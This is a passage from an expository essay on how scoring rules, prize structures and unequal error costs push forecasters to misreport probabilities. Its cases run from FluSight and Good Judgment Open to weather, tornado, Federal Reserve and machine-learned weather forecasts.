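The new version was not quite proper either. CDC replaced any score below −10 with −10, so that a team would not receive minus infinity for giving the actual outcome zero probability. Bracher and Reich, by then co-authors, noted in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this limit makes the log score improper. A forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting zero for any bin they believe has a probability below about 0.012%, because the loss is capped and they can move that probability to other bins. But doing this with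 even 130 bins would raise the expected score by less than 0.006, about a tenth of the average gain from sharpening in Bracher's reanalysis.

After the Covid-19 pandemic, FluSight moved to forecasts of hospital admissions. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the seasons since 2021/22 with the weighted interval score, which is proper. For each of several prediction intervals, the score adds the interval's width to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* ranks models by a relative version of this score, in which a baseline model scores 1.

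### Questions that can close early

Good Judgment Open is a public website where volunteers forecast world events. The company behind it grew out of the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2021 the site scored forecasters with what Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, call a participation-rate weighted Brier score. If a question opens at time *t*₀ and closes at *t*₂, and a forecaster first makes a forecast at *t*₁, the score is

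(1/(*t*₂ − *t*₀)) ∫ Brier(*p*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₁ to *t*₂.

The score is the forecaster's average Brier score multiplied by the share of the time the question was open during which they had a forecast standing. The site may also subtract the crowd's score, but no individual forecaster controls the crowd's score, so subtracting it doesn't change the best forecast to report.

The Brier score is proper on any given day, but the formula divides by the number of days the question stayed open, which can depend on the outcome. If a question due to run for 100 days closes after 10, each of those 10 days counts for a tenth of the score, instead of the hundredth it would count for if the question ran to the end. The early closing therefore acts as an outcome weight.

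In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening at the halfway point of a question's scheduled life and can't happen later. If it happens, the question closes at once. If it doesn't, the forecaster reports 0 for the second half, which costs nothing. Reporting *x* during the first half therefore has an expected penalty of

0.6(1 − *x*)² + 0.4 × ½*x*².

The expected penalty is 0.168 for an honest report of 60% and falls to its minimum, 0.150, at a report of 75%. Sempere and Lawsen describe this as a 12% improvement, which is the difference as a share of the lower penalty. As a share of the honest penalty, it is 11%. Under an ordinary Brier score, reporting 75% instead of 60% would have raised the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.26.

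The odds formula for outcome weights gives the same answer. Closing the question halfway through doubles the weight on the first half, so the best report doubles the believed odds from 1.5 to 3. In general, if the event can only happen at one early moment, the best report is the believed odds divided by the fraction of the question's scheduled life that will have passed by then.

| Belief | When the question closes if the event happens | Best report before then |
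|---|---|---|
| 60% | Halfway | 75% |
| 10% | After 2 of 52 weeks | 74% |
| 1% | After 1 day of 2 years | 88% |

Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for the last case, but their general formula gives 88%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% can cut the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026 by reporting 74% instead. Distortions of this size are most likely for sudden crises. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a two-year question about nuclear war that opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, when an accurate forecast would have been especially valuable.

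As evidence that forecasts followed the incentive, they cite a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The crowd's forecast started high, then fell faster than the passing of time seemed to justify. They calculate how a forecast starting at 66% should have declined over the question's 182 days. They also apply Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a change from how long the current situation has lasted. Since Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, the rule gives about a 7% chance that he would leave office during those 182 days.

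The scoring rule alone doesn't account for that gap. If the risk of Prayut leaving was the same every day, someone who believed the total chance was 7% would do best to report about 30% on the first day, and someone who believed it was 24% would do best to report 66%. Large protests were demanding his resignation at the time, so forecasters may sincerely have put the chance well above 7%. One question isn't enough to tell whether they were hedging or alarmed, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters raised their numbers on purpose. They think it more likely that people learned from the scores they received, or that those who happened to start with high forecasts rose in the rankings.

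Their clearest evidence of deliberate hedging involves a different motive, the impatience that Hoga and Lehmann modeled. On CSET-Foretell, a site run by a research center at Georgetown University, a forecaster in the top 1% commented on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. The forecaster wrote that a yes would earn a lot of points, while a no would probably come only after they had stopped caring about their score. Such impatience could affect even a score that divides by the right length of time.

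The flaw may also have influenced research on how to combine forecasts. The Good Judgment Project improved its crowd forecasts by *extremizing* them, which means moving them toward 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which an event has a 25% chance of happening each day for several days. Extremizing forecasts that are already accurate lowers the expected penalty from 0.193 to 0.182 under the participation-weighted score, but raises it from 0.154 to 0.160 under a corrected version. They think the flaw had little overall effect on the project's findings, because the project beat its rivals by far more than such a flaw could explain.

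Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the original tournament, but that the other participants had voted against a correction. The company's in-house platform for its "superforecasters", recruited from the top 2% of the public site, already used a proper rule. It is unclear whether the public site has since changed its scoring rule.

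A simple fix is to divide by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length, so that each day's weight is fixed in advance, like a question weight. Metaculus does this by giving forecasters a score of 0 for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. Its example is a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is yes. However, someone who correctly predicted an early landing gets a surprisingly small score, and the site added an explanation after enough users complained.

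The way a site scores participation can also affect which questions people answer. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 gains by skipping any question where the probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. If a site adds up points instead, forecasters gain by answering every question, including those they know nothing about. Either Lawsen, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, or his co-author judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus replaced that points system in late 2023, and many of its tournaments now hide the crowd's forecast at first.

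### Prizes for the top places

Many contests give a prize only to the forecaster with the best total score. Even if the score is proper, this changes which forecast is best to report, because a forecaster wants to beat the others and the margin doesn't matter.

Suppose two people forecast a single event, and the one with the better Brier score wins. One believes the probability is 70% and knows that the other will report 80%. If they report 70%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, so they have a 30% chance of winning by their own estimate. If they report 81%, they win if the event happens, which raises their chance to 70%. The other forecaster can reason in the same way, so each has a reason to report a higher probability than the other.

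In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modeled a forecaster who cares about both their own score and doing better than a rival. They found that this forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

Luck and exaggeration both matter less as a contest adds questions, but exaggeration can still help in contests with more questions than organizers might expect. Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests of five questions about quantities, in which 31 people competed for the top three places. One competitor knew the exact distribution for every question. This person finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time when reporting it honestly, compared with 9.7% by pure luck. They could raise their chance to 17.3% by distorting the forecasts for two questions.

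In another simulation, 35 people answered ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five less often than unskilled ones, because the unskilled forecasters made more extreme forecasts and were occasionally right by luck.

Forecasters have acted on such incentives. Besides MacKay's account of his own football contest, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, cite winners who reported more extreme probabilities than they believed. One was Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data science competition website Kaggle. But exaggeration will be more common among winners than among entrants in general, because it increases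 the chance of finishing first as well as the chance of finishing near the bottom.

Competition can also discourage people from sharing what they know. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, participation in the first round was so low that the organizers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. A top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realizing that sharing didn't benefit them. This shows that at least some experienced forecasters respond to the prize, although withholding information is not the same as misreporting a forecast.

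### When the best forecaster should moderate

Monroe and colleagues proved that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moderating their forecasts, however many events the contest includes. An honest report is therefore not always the best one, even in a long contest. The mathematician David Aldous had expressed the more common view in 2019, writing that honesty is best in the long run. On that view, the most skilled forecaster should win if there are enough questions, so nobody should gain much by exaggerating.

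In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the others know nothing and report 50% each time. Suppose the likelier outcome of each event has an 80% chance. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 80%, they beat the others as long as fewer than 35% of events go the unlikely way. If they report 65%, halfway to the others' 50%, they win as long as fewer than 42.5% do. Their expected score is worse than if they had reported honestly, but it is still well ahead of the others', and their actual score varies less.

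| Number of events | Chance of winning, reporting 80% | Chance of winning, reporting 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 97% |
| 30 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Adding events doesn't bring the best report back to 80%, so Aldous's claim fails in that sense. But the advantage of moderating falls from 9 percentage points with 10 events to less than 1 with 50, so a forecaster in a long contest has little to gain or lose by moderating. The proof therefore shows that the prize stops giving the leader a reason to report accurately, but not that many leaders will bother to misreport.

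Monroe and colleagues' theorem still holds if the other forecasters depart a little from 50%. If the informed forecaster knows that each likelier outcome has a 90% chance, then with 32 or more events, reporting 70% for each of them is better than any set of reports that differ from the honest ones by an average of about 4 percentage points or less. So no stable pattern of play, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, keeps everyone that close to honest. The stable pattern for more than two events is still unknown. The uninformed forecasters would presumably exaggerate, since they have no other way to catch up.

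The same explanation fits this result, Lichtendahl and Winkler's, and MacKay's football contest. Exaggerating a forecast makes its score more variable, which helps a forecaster who is behind. Moving the forecast toward the crowd's makes the score less variable, which helps a forecaster who is ahead keep the lead.

Between these extremes, Monroe and colleagues found that contestants report nearly honestly in a contest between exactly two people if two conditions hold. Each must be unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes that the final margin could vary widely, and each must think their chance of winning is roughly 20% to 80%. A slightly better score on one event then raises the chance of winning nearly in proportion to the improvement. Maximizing the chance of winning is therefore almost the same as maximizing the expected score, which contestants do by reporting honestly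 under a proper rule.

Under these conditions, the largest possible misreport on any event shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes about 16 times as many events. But if one contestant is even slightly more skilled, a long enough contest will separate their scores, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't cover contests with more contestants, where Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters to exaggerate because each has to beat the luckiest of many rivals. This is a conjecture, but it fits the behavior of the winners they cite.

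### Prizes that reward honesty

Organizers can reduce the problem by dividing the prize money according to scores. Metaculus has used two formulas for this. The older one made each forecaster's share proportional to the exponential of their total score, multiplied by how much of the tournament they had covered. The total score was a sum of logarithms, each comparing a forecast with the median of the other forecasts.

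The exponential undoes the logarithm, so with natural logarithms, keeping a forecast of *p* on a question with a median of *m* would multiply a forecaster's share by *p*/*m* if the event happened and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) if it didn't. This is a linear rule, the textbook example of an improper score. With base-2 logarithms, the reward for exaggeration is even larger. If the median was 50% and a forecaster believed 60%, an honest report would multiply their share by 1.04 on average, and a report of 99.9% would multiply it by 1.20. The exaggerated report would also have a 40% chance of leaving them with almost nothing, which probably deterred most people from trying it on many questions.

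Since March 2024, Metaculus has based prizes on the Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. It adds up each forecaster's Peer scores over all questions and gives them a share of the prize pool proportional to the square of their total. Forecasters with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

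That description is accurate for forecasters with high totals. If the rest of the prize pool stays fixed, the odds of the best report equal the believed odds times the ratio of the forecaster's final total if the event happens to their final total if it doesn't. When one question can change the total only slightly, this ratio is close to 1, so the best report is close to what the forecaster believes. The table shows the best report for a belief of 70% when everyone else has reported 50%.

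| Expected total from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 500 | 74% |
| 300 | 79% |
| 200 | 99.9%, the highest allowed |

At a total of 200, the forecaster's best strategy is to gamble, because a wrong forecast can't reduce the prize below zero. The formula therefore encourages leading forecasters in long tournaments to report honestly, but rewards exaggeration by those with low totals and by everyone in short tournaments.

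If there must be a single winner, the organizers can choose that person by a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues designed one in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2023). With *n* forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier penalty, forecaster *i* wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*i*'s score − the average score of the others).

The contestants' chances of winning always add up to 1. Each person's chance rises in direct proportion to their own score, so if the score is proper, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the others do.

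The drawback is that luck plays a large part in who wins. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and there are two forecasters, one who reports 70% and one who reports 50%. The better forecaster has a 58% chance of winning if the event happens and a 38% chance if it doesn't, or 52% overall.

For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Winning one more lottery never hurts, so forecasters should still report honestly on each event. This holds only if what a forecaster knows about one event doesn't change their beliefs about the others, so it would fail for a set of questions about the same war. The best forecaster slowly becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. If every event were like the one above, the better forecaster would need about 1,700 events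 to have a 95% chance of winning. If both reported honestly and the highest total score won, about 60 would be enough.

An organizer who mainly wants to identify the best forecaster may therefore prefer the ordinary contest. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that it usually still picks one of the best, even when the reports are far from honest. For organizers who also need usable probabilities, they suggest showing less of the leaderboard, so that forecasters don't know whether they are far ahead or behind. They also suggest a compromise based on work by Frongillo and colleagues (2021), in which organizers drop the lowest scorers and choose the winner by a lottery that strongly favors high totals.

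## What the records of working forecasters show

Unlike contest entrants, most working forecasters have no scoring formula to look up, but they know that some errors do more harm than others. A missed tornado can kill people, for example, while a false alarm mostly wastes their time. If forecasters respond to this difference in harm, it acts like outcome weights and biases their forecasts. Researchers can then try to work out what difference in harm would have justified a forecaster's errors.

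### Chances of rain

In the early 1970s, Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler surveyed US weather forecasters by questionnaire on how they arrived at their rain probabilities and what they took them to mean. Murphy and Winkler also checked the forecasts against the weather. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. Forecasters who get daily feedback can therefore be well calibrated, even though the public may judge some of their errors more harshly than others.

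The Weather Channel, a US television and internet company, had a worse record. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Its same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 2.9 percentage points from October to March and 8.6 points from April to September.

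The same-day figures may exaggerate the problem. The channel's forecasts covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., but Bickel and Kim counted only rain that fell after they collected the forecast. Next-day forecasts don't have this mismatch, and they were still 3.4 points too high on average.

A popular explanation for this "wet bias" is that people blame the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic but don't mind unexpected sunshine. If this blame worked like a fixed outcome weight, it would multiply the odds by the same factor at every probability, which doesn't fit the channel's record. Reporting 20% when the chance is 5.5% multiplies the odds by 4.3, and with that factor it should have rained after only 13% of the channel's 40% forecasts. But its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

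Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel's editing software caused the bias. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would match the new description. The program counted any chance up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. The automated system also produced odd forecasts without much human editing. Forecasts for eight days ahead, which people rarely edited, were 5.2 points too high, and 4,082 of them gave a 60% chance while only 95 gave a 50% chance.

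Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later examined 12.8 million forecasts from the channel, the National Weather Service and a third provider, at 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the average April to September forecast was above or below the actual frequency of rain.

| Days ahead | Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Weather Channel, 2008–10 | Weather Service, 2008–10 |
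|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −3.0 |
| 2 | +4.9 | −0.2 | −4.5 |
| 3 | +4.4 | −2.6 | −6.0 |

Viewers presumably disliked surprise rain as much in 2009 as in 2005, so a change in the channel's methods explains why the bias nearly disappeared more easily than unequal blame does. But the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different locations.

The Weather Service's forecasts look too low partly because Bickel and colleagues counted every blank on its website as 0%. The website didn't show chances of 0%, but it usually didn't show 10% either. For this to explain the whole 6-point gap in forecasts made three days ahead, 60% of all those forecasts would have to be 10% chances left blank. That is unlikely, since many of the blanks must have been 0% forecasts.

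### Tornado warnings

A tornado warning is a yes-or-no decision, so how much evidence forecasters need before issuing one depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado. If a false alarm does harm *C* and a missed tornado does harm *L*, the forecaster should issue a warning when the probability of a tornado is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If false alarms start to matter more, this threshold rises, so forecasters issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

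This seems to have happened in the United States in 2012. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) studied the national record of warnings from 1986 to 2016 and linked the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri.

| | Before 2012 | 2012–16 |
|---|---|---|
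| Tornadoes with a warning in advance | 66% (2008–11) | 53% |
| Tornadoes with a first warning only after they had formed | 9% (2008–11) | 12% |
| Average lead time of advance warnings | 18.8 minutes (1986–2011) | 15.6 minutes |

A drop in detection could also mean that forecasters had become less skilled. To separate skill from reluctance to warn, Brooks and Correia use a model in which forecasters issue a warning when the evidence for a tornado passes a threshold. The strength of the evidence follows one normal distribution for storms that produce tornadoes and another, with a lower average, for storms that don't. The distance between the two averages measures skill. From 2012, both detections and false alarms fell about as much as the model predicts if forecasters raised their threshold and their skill stayed the same.

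The model also gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff between missed tornadoes and false alarms. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider produces a tornado, and they put the distance between the averages at 1 to 1.35 standard deviations just before the change. At a distance of 1.2, forecasters who issue a warning whenever the probability is above about 12% give advance warning of 66% of tornadoes, and about 75% of their warnings are false alarms. If they wait until the probability is about 17%, they give advance warning of 53% of tornadoes, and about 69% of their warnings are false alarms. A forecaster with the lower threshold treats a missed tornado as about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and one with the higher threshold treats it as about five times as bad.

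The Weather Service also cut the default length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes in 2012, which makes the cause less certain. Shorter warnings expire before some tornadoes form, so they reduce detections and lead times even if forecasters need no more evidence than before. This could explain why lead times fell by similar amounts for weak and strong tornadoes. A higher threshold for issuing warnings better explains why the share of tornadoes with advance warning fell mainly among the weakest, which probably give forecasters less evidence. Changes in the mix of weak and strong tornadoes account for less than a tenth of the fall. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where there was no new emphasis on false alarms, changed little or not at all.

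Forecasters had moved the other way in the late 1990s. According to Glahn (2005), an earlier analysis by Brooks found that the record for those years was consistent with a change in the threshold, which improved detection but slightly increased false alarms. When NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, missed its false-alarm target for 2005, it cited surveys in which emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" in exchange for longer lead times and greater accuracy.

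These shifts are the best evidence in this section that working forecasters respond when some errors have worse consequences than others, but they don't show dishonesty. A warning doesn't state a probability, so a forecaster can require more evidence before issuing one without misreporting any belief. The official targets also may not reflect all of the forecasters' concerns. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (2024) that the targets are the same for tornadoes of every intensity.

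### Estimating costs from economic forecasts

Economists usually publish single-number forecasts, and many of these are too high or too low on average. Researchers traditionally concluded that the forecasters used their information badly. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) instead asked how much worse an error in one direction would have to be than an equal error in the other for the forecasts to be the best possible.

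Their method assumes that the loss is *α*|*e*|ᵖ when a forecast is too low by *e*, and (1 − *α*)|*e*|ᵖ when it is too high by the same amount. If *α* is one half, the two losses are equal. If *p* is 1, the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and the best forecast is the value that the outcome has probability *α* of falling below.

Suppose growth falls below an economist's forecast in 30 of 100 quarters. The estimate of *α* is then 0.3. An economist with good information would make such forecasts if the penalty for being too high were 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, the penalty for being too low. Equal penalties would give an *α* of 0.5. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error is about 0.05, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With 20 forecasts, the standard error is about 0.10, and an estimate of 0.3 would barely be distinguishable from 0.5.

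If *p* is 2, the loss rises with the square of the error, and the estimate of *α* also depends on the size of each error. The basic estimate is then the total error of the forecasts that were too high, divided by the total error of all forecasts, ignoring signs. If the high forecasts missed by 40 points in total and the low ones by 60, *α* is 0.4, and the loss from a forecast that is too high is 1.5 times the loss from a low one with an error of the same size.

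Some value of *α* will always fit the average error, so this calculation alone can't show that a forecaster was rational. Elliott and colleagues therefore check whether the same *α* fits in different circumstances. Suppose the economist's forecasts are too high 10% of the time after strong growth and 50% of the time after weak growth. The overall rate could still be 30%, but no single *α* fits both cases. Either the economist ignored useful information about past growth, or the relative penalties for forecasting too high and too low changed.

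Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied the squared version to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. They studied 108 people who had each forecast output growth, unadjusted for inflation, in at least 20 quarters. For 90 of them, the forecasts were too low on average. When the researchers assumed that forecasters treated errors in either direction as equally bad, between 19 and 56 forecasters failed the test of rationality at the 5% level, depending on which past information the test used. When they dropped that assumption, the share who failed fell close to the 5% expected by chance in most versions of the test. Most estimates of *α* were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the two kinds of error had to be weighted only mildly unequally.

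Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is weak evidence, because short records give it little power to detect irrational forecasts. They also looked for signs that the estimated losses match those forecasters face at work. In another survey, which lists forecasters' employers, the estimates for six academics were closer to one half than those for 12 industry economists and 15 bank economists. That makes sense if academics lose less from being wrong in one direction, but the groups are too small to confirm this.

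### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation before each meeting on interest rates and publish the forecasts about five years later. *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008) found that these forecasts tended to be too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and too high from then until mid-1998. The working version, *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005), puts the later bias at about half a percentage point and estimates *α* using squared errors.

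| | Before Volcker | From Volcker on |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters used | 41 | 76 |
| Typical forecast | Too low | Too high |
| Estimated *α* (standard error) | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.80 (0.05) |
| Costlier error | Too high, by 3 times | Too low, by 4 times |

Once the model allowed for errors in one direction being worse than errors in the other, the tests found no sign that the staff had wasted information. Capistrán's explanation is that the Federal Reserve had become more worried about high inflation. A cautious central bank would rather overestimate inflation than underestimate it, so it forecasts more inflation than it really expects.

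The cost ratios in the table are much less certain than they look. Two standard errors either side of 0.80 is a range of 0.70 to 0.90, so low forecasts could cost between 2.3 and 9 times as much as high ones. For the earlier period, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to about 30.

The staff may also have sincerely expected the wrong inflation rate. Inflation rose for much of the 1970s and then fell, so people who learned slowly would have forecast too little inflation in the first period and too much in the second. Capistrán argues that learning can't easily explain why the errors changed direction or lasted so long. The length of the later period, almost 19 years, is a good argument against slow learning, but slow learning would produce the change of direction.

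Or the staff may have misjudged policy rather than the economy. Their forecasts depend on what they assume the Federal Reserve will do. If the Fed fought inflation harder after 1979 than they assumed, inflation would have come in below their forecasts even if they had reported exactly what they expected.

The testimony about the consequences of forecast errors is also mixed. Capistrán quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman, who recalled that a central bank draws far more political criticism for raising rates early to prevent inflation than for cutting them early to prevent unemployment. This supports the idea that the consequences are unequal, but it suggests that forecasting too much inflation was the riskier error. The estimate for the mid-1990s, when Blinder was at the bank, suggests that forecasting too little was riskier.

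### Experts who say they made the right mistake

Political experts sometimes defend a failed forecast by saying that the opposite mistake would have been worse. An expert who warned of a coup that never came might say it was better to be alarmed than unprepared. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this defence in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, experts in this project of almost 20 years rated from 0 to 10 how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election.

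Tetlock calculated value-adjusted scores, which reduce the penalty for errors in the direction an expert considers less harmful. Suppose coups happen in two of ten countries. One expert gives each country a 60% chance of a coup, and another gives each 20%. The table shows their average Brier penalties when countries that had a coup are weighted more heavily.

| How much more a country with a coup counts | Expert who said 60% | Expert who said 20% |
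|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 times | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 6 times | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The alarmed expert scores better once a country with a coup counts more than about 2.7 times as much as one without. At a weight of six, someone who believes the chance is 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 60%. The defence is therefore coherent, but experts can use it to excuse almost any exaggeration if they choose the weight after seeing the results. Announcing such a score in advance would also reward experts for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Tetlock applied the score to forecasts that experts had already made, so they couldn't adjust their answers to exploit it.

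Value adjustments mattered most for the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea. According to LeCompte's review *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs predicted change too often and did worse than the more flexible and self-critical "foxes". The adjustments narrowed the gap between the two groups but didn't close it, so the hedgehogs' priorities explain at most part of their poor record. Fear of missing a disaster could explain why an expert exaggerates the chance of collapse, but not why the same expert also exaggerates the chance of improvement.

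### Mistaken beliefs, unequal costs and reputation

Researchers can't tell from a calibration record whether a forecaster held a mistaken belief or misreported what they believed. Forecasters may misreport because errors in one direction hurt them more than errors in the other, or because they want to look skilled. Error statistics can't identify the motive without further assumptions. Patton and Timmermann show that researchers can test forecasts without knowing the forecaster's loss function, but only by assuming more about how the quantity being forecast behaves.

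An unbiased record has the same problem, because a mistaken belief can cancel out the effect of unequal penalties for forecasting too high or too low. In their study of growth forecasts, Elliott and colleagues calculate that a bias of 3.5 standard errors can be almost undetectable if the penalties push forecasts far enough the other way.

Reputation is harder to model than cost, because it depends on what clients think of a forecaster's ability. An analyst whose own model predicts 4% growth when everyone else says 2% may report 2.5%, since being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. An unknown analyst with the same 4% prediction may report 5%, because one striking success attracts more clients than many ordinary forecasts. Elliott and colleagues cite several models in which forecasters who are paid for their perceived ability don't simply report what they know. In 1996, Tilman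 Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann tested one such model, in which weaker forecasters imitate the habits of better ones. The data contradicted it. The forecasts were biased in ways typical of inaccurate forecasters, which suggests that the forecasters held mistaken beliefs.

The most direct evidence would be a second, confidential forecast, made by the same person at the same time and paid under a proper scoring rule. Any difference between the two forecasts would measure the misreporting, as long as the payment didn't distort the confidential one, as some payment schemes did in laboratory experiments. If the forecasts matched, the error in the public one would come from what the forecaster believed.

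A change in the consequences of errors can also help distinguish the explanations if forecasters' information stays the same. The tornado record comes closest to such a test, but warning length also changed, which confounds the comparison. Another test is to show forecasters their own record, which should correct a mistaken belief but gives them no reason to stop guarding against an error that still has serious consequences.

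Uncertainty may also help distinguish shading from slow learning. Forecasters who shade their forecasts because errors in one direction are worse for them should shade more when they are less sure, as the tilting formula implies. The Federal Reserve's forecasts after 1979 fit this pattern, since they were further above actual inflation when private forecasters disagreed more. But disagreement may also be greatest when the economy is changing quickly, which is when slow learners make their largest errors. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, use the same asymmetry to explain disagreement itself. If forecasters differ in how much worse one kind of error is for them, their forecasts should spread further apart when inflation is more variable, even if they all have the same information.

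To detect reputational motives, researchers could compare named and anonymous forecasts by the same people, or forecasts made before and after forecasters see their rivals' forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't publish names, but this doesn't fully remove the motive, because participants may submit the same figures they give to clients. Elliott and colleagues recommend collecting data on how much forecasters lose from errors of each size and direction. Researchers could then check whether a bank economist whose forecasts imply that being too high is 1.5 times as bad as being too low really loses that much more.

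## Weather and risk models trained or judged on weighted errors

Researchers have to infer how heavily a working forecaster is penalized for an error, but they choose the penalty when they train a model. They can also train the same model on the same data with two different penalties and attribute the difference in its forecasts to the penalty. Concern for reputation and reluctance to exaggerate can affect people's forecasts but not a model's, so a model's forecasts should be closer than people's to the report that minimizes the expected penalty.

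### Squared error and blurred maps

Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of four neighboring map squares, each equally likely.

| Forecast | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|
| 20 mm on one square, none on the others | 600 |
| No rain anywhere | 400 |
| 5 mm on every square | 300 |

If a forecast puts the storm in one square and it lands in another, it scores worse than a forecast of no rain because it contains two errors, one where the rain fell and one where it was predicted. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

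The best report under squared error is the mean, and each square's mean is 5 mm, so a forecaster who spreads the rain evenly isn't being dishonest. But none of the four possible outcomes looks like the resulting map. Anyone who reads it as a picture of tomorrow's weather will expect drizzle everywhere and no storm.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculated how much blurring is best. Let *σ* be the forecast's amplitude, meaning the size of its ups and downs relative to the real ones, and let *ρ* be its correlation with the real weather. The expected squared error, as a multiple of the weather's own variance, is

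*σ*² + 1 − 2*σρ*,

which is smallest when *σ* = *ρ*. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic amplitude has an expected error of 1, no better than a flat map of the average. Halving the amplitude lowers the error to 0.75. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so training on squared error flattens them most.

Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry changed the loss to remove this incentive. They split the squared error at each spatial scale into a part due to wrong amplitude and a part due to poor correlation, then altered the second part so that shrinking the amplitude no longer reduces it. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the new penalty is 1 at full amplitude and 1.25 at half. Retraining GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather model, with the new loss took about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a model of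 this size from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year.

Subich and colleagues compared the two versions on forecasts for 2022. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variability at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, which they treat as the limit of its effective resolution. They put the retrained model's limit at 160 km. But the two limits reflect different faults, because at wavelengths shorter than its limit the original has too little detail and the retrained model has too much.

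The improvement in storms is easier to interpret. The original model forecast tropical cyclones that were too weak, increasingly so at longer range. The retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in its training data, which are slightly too weak, and its position errors were no larger than the original's. The added detail also carried some information. When the researchers combined nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, the retrained model had a better CRPS, while the squared error of the combined average barely changed.

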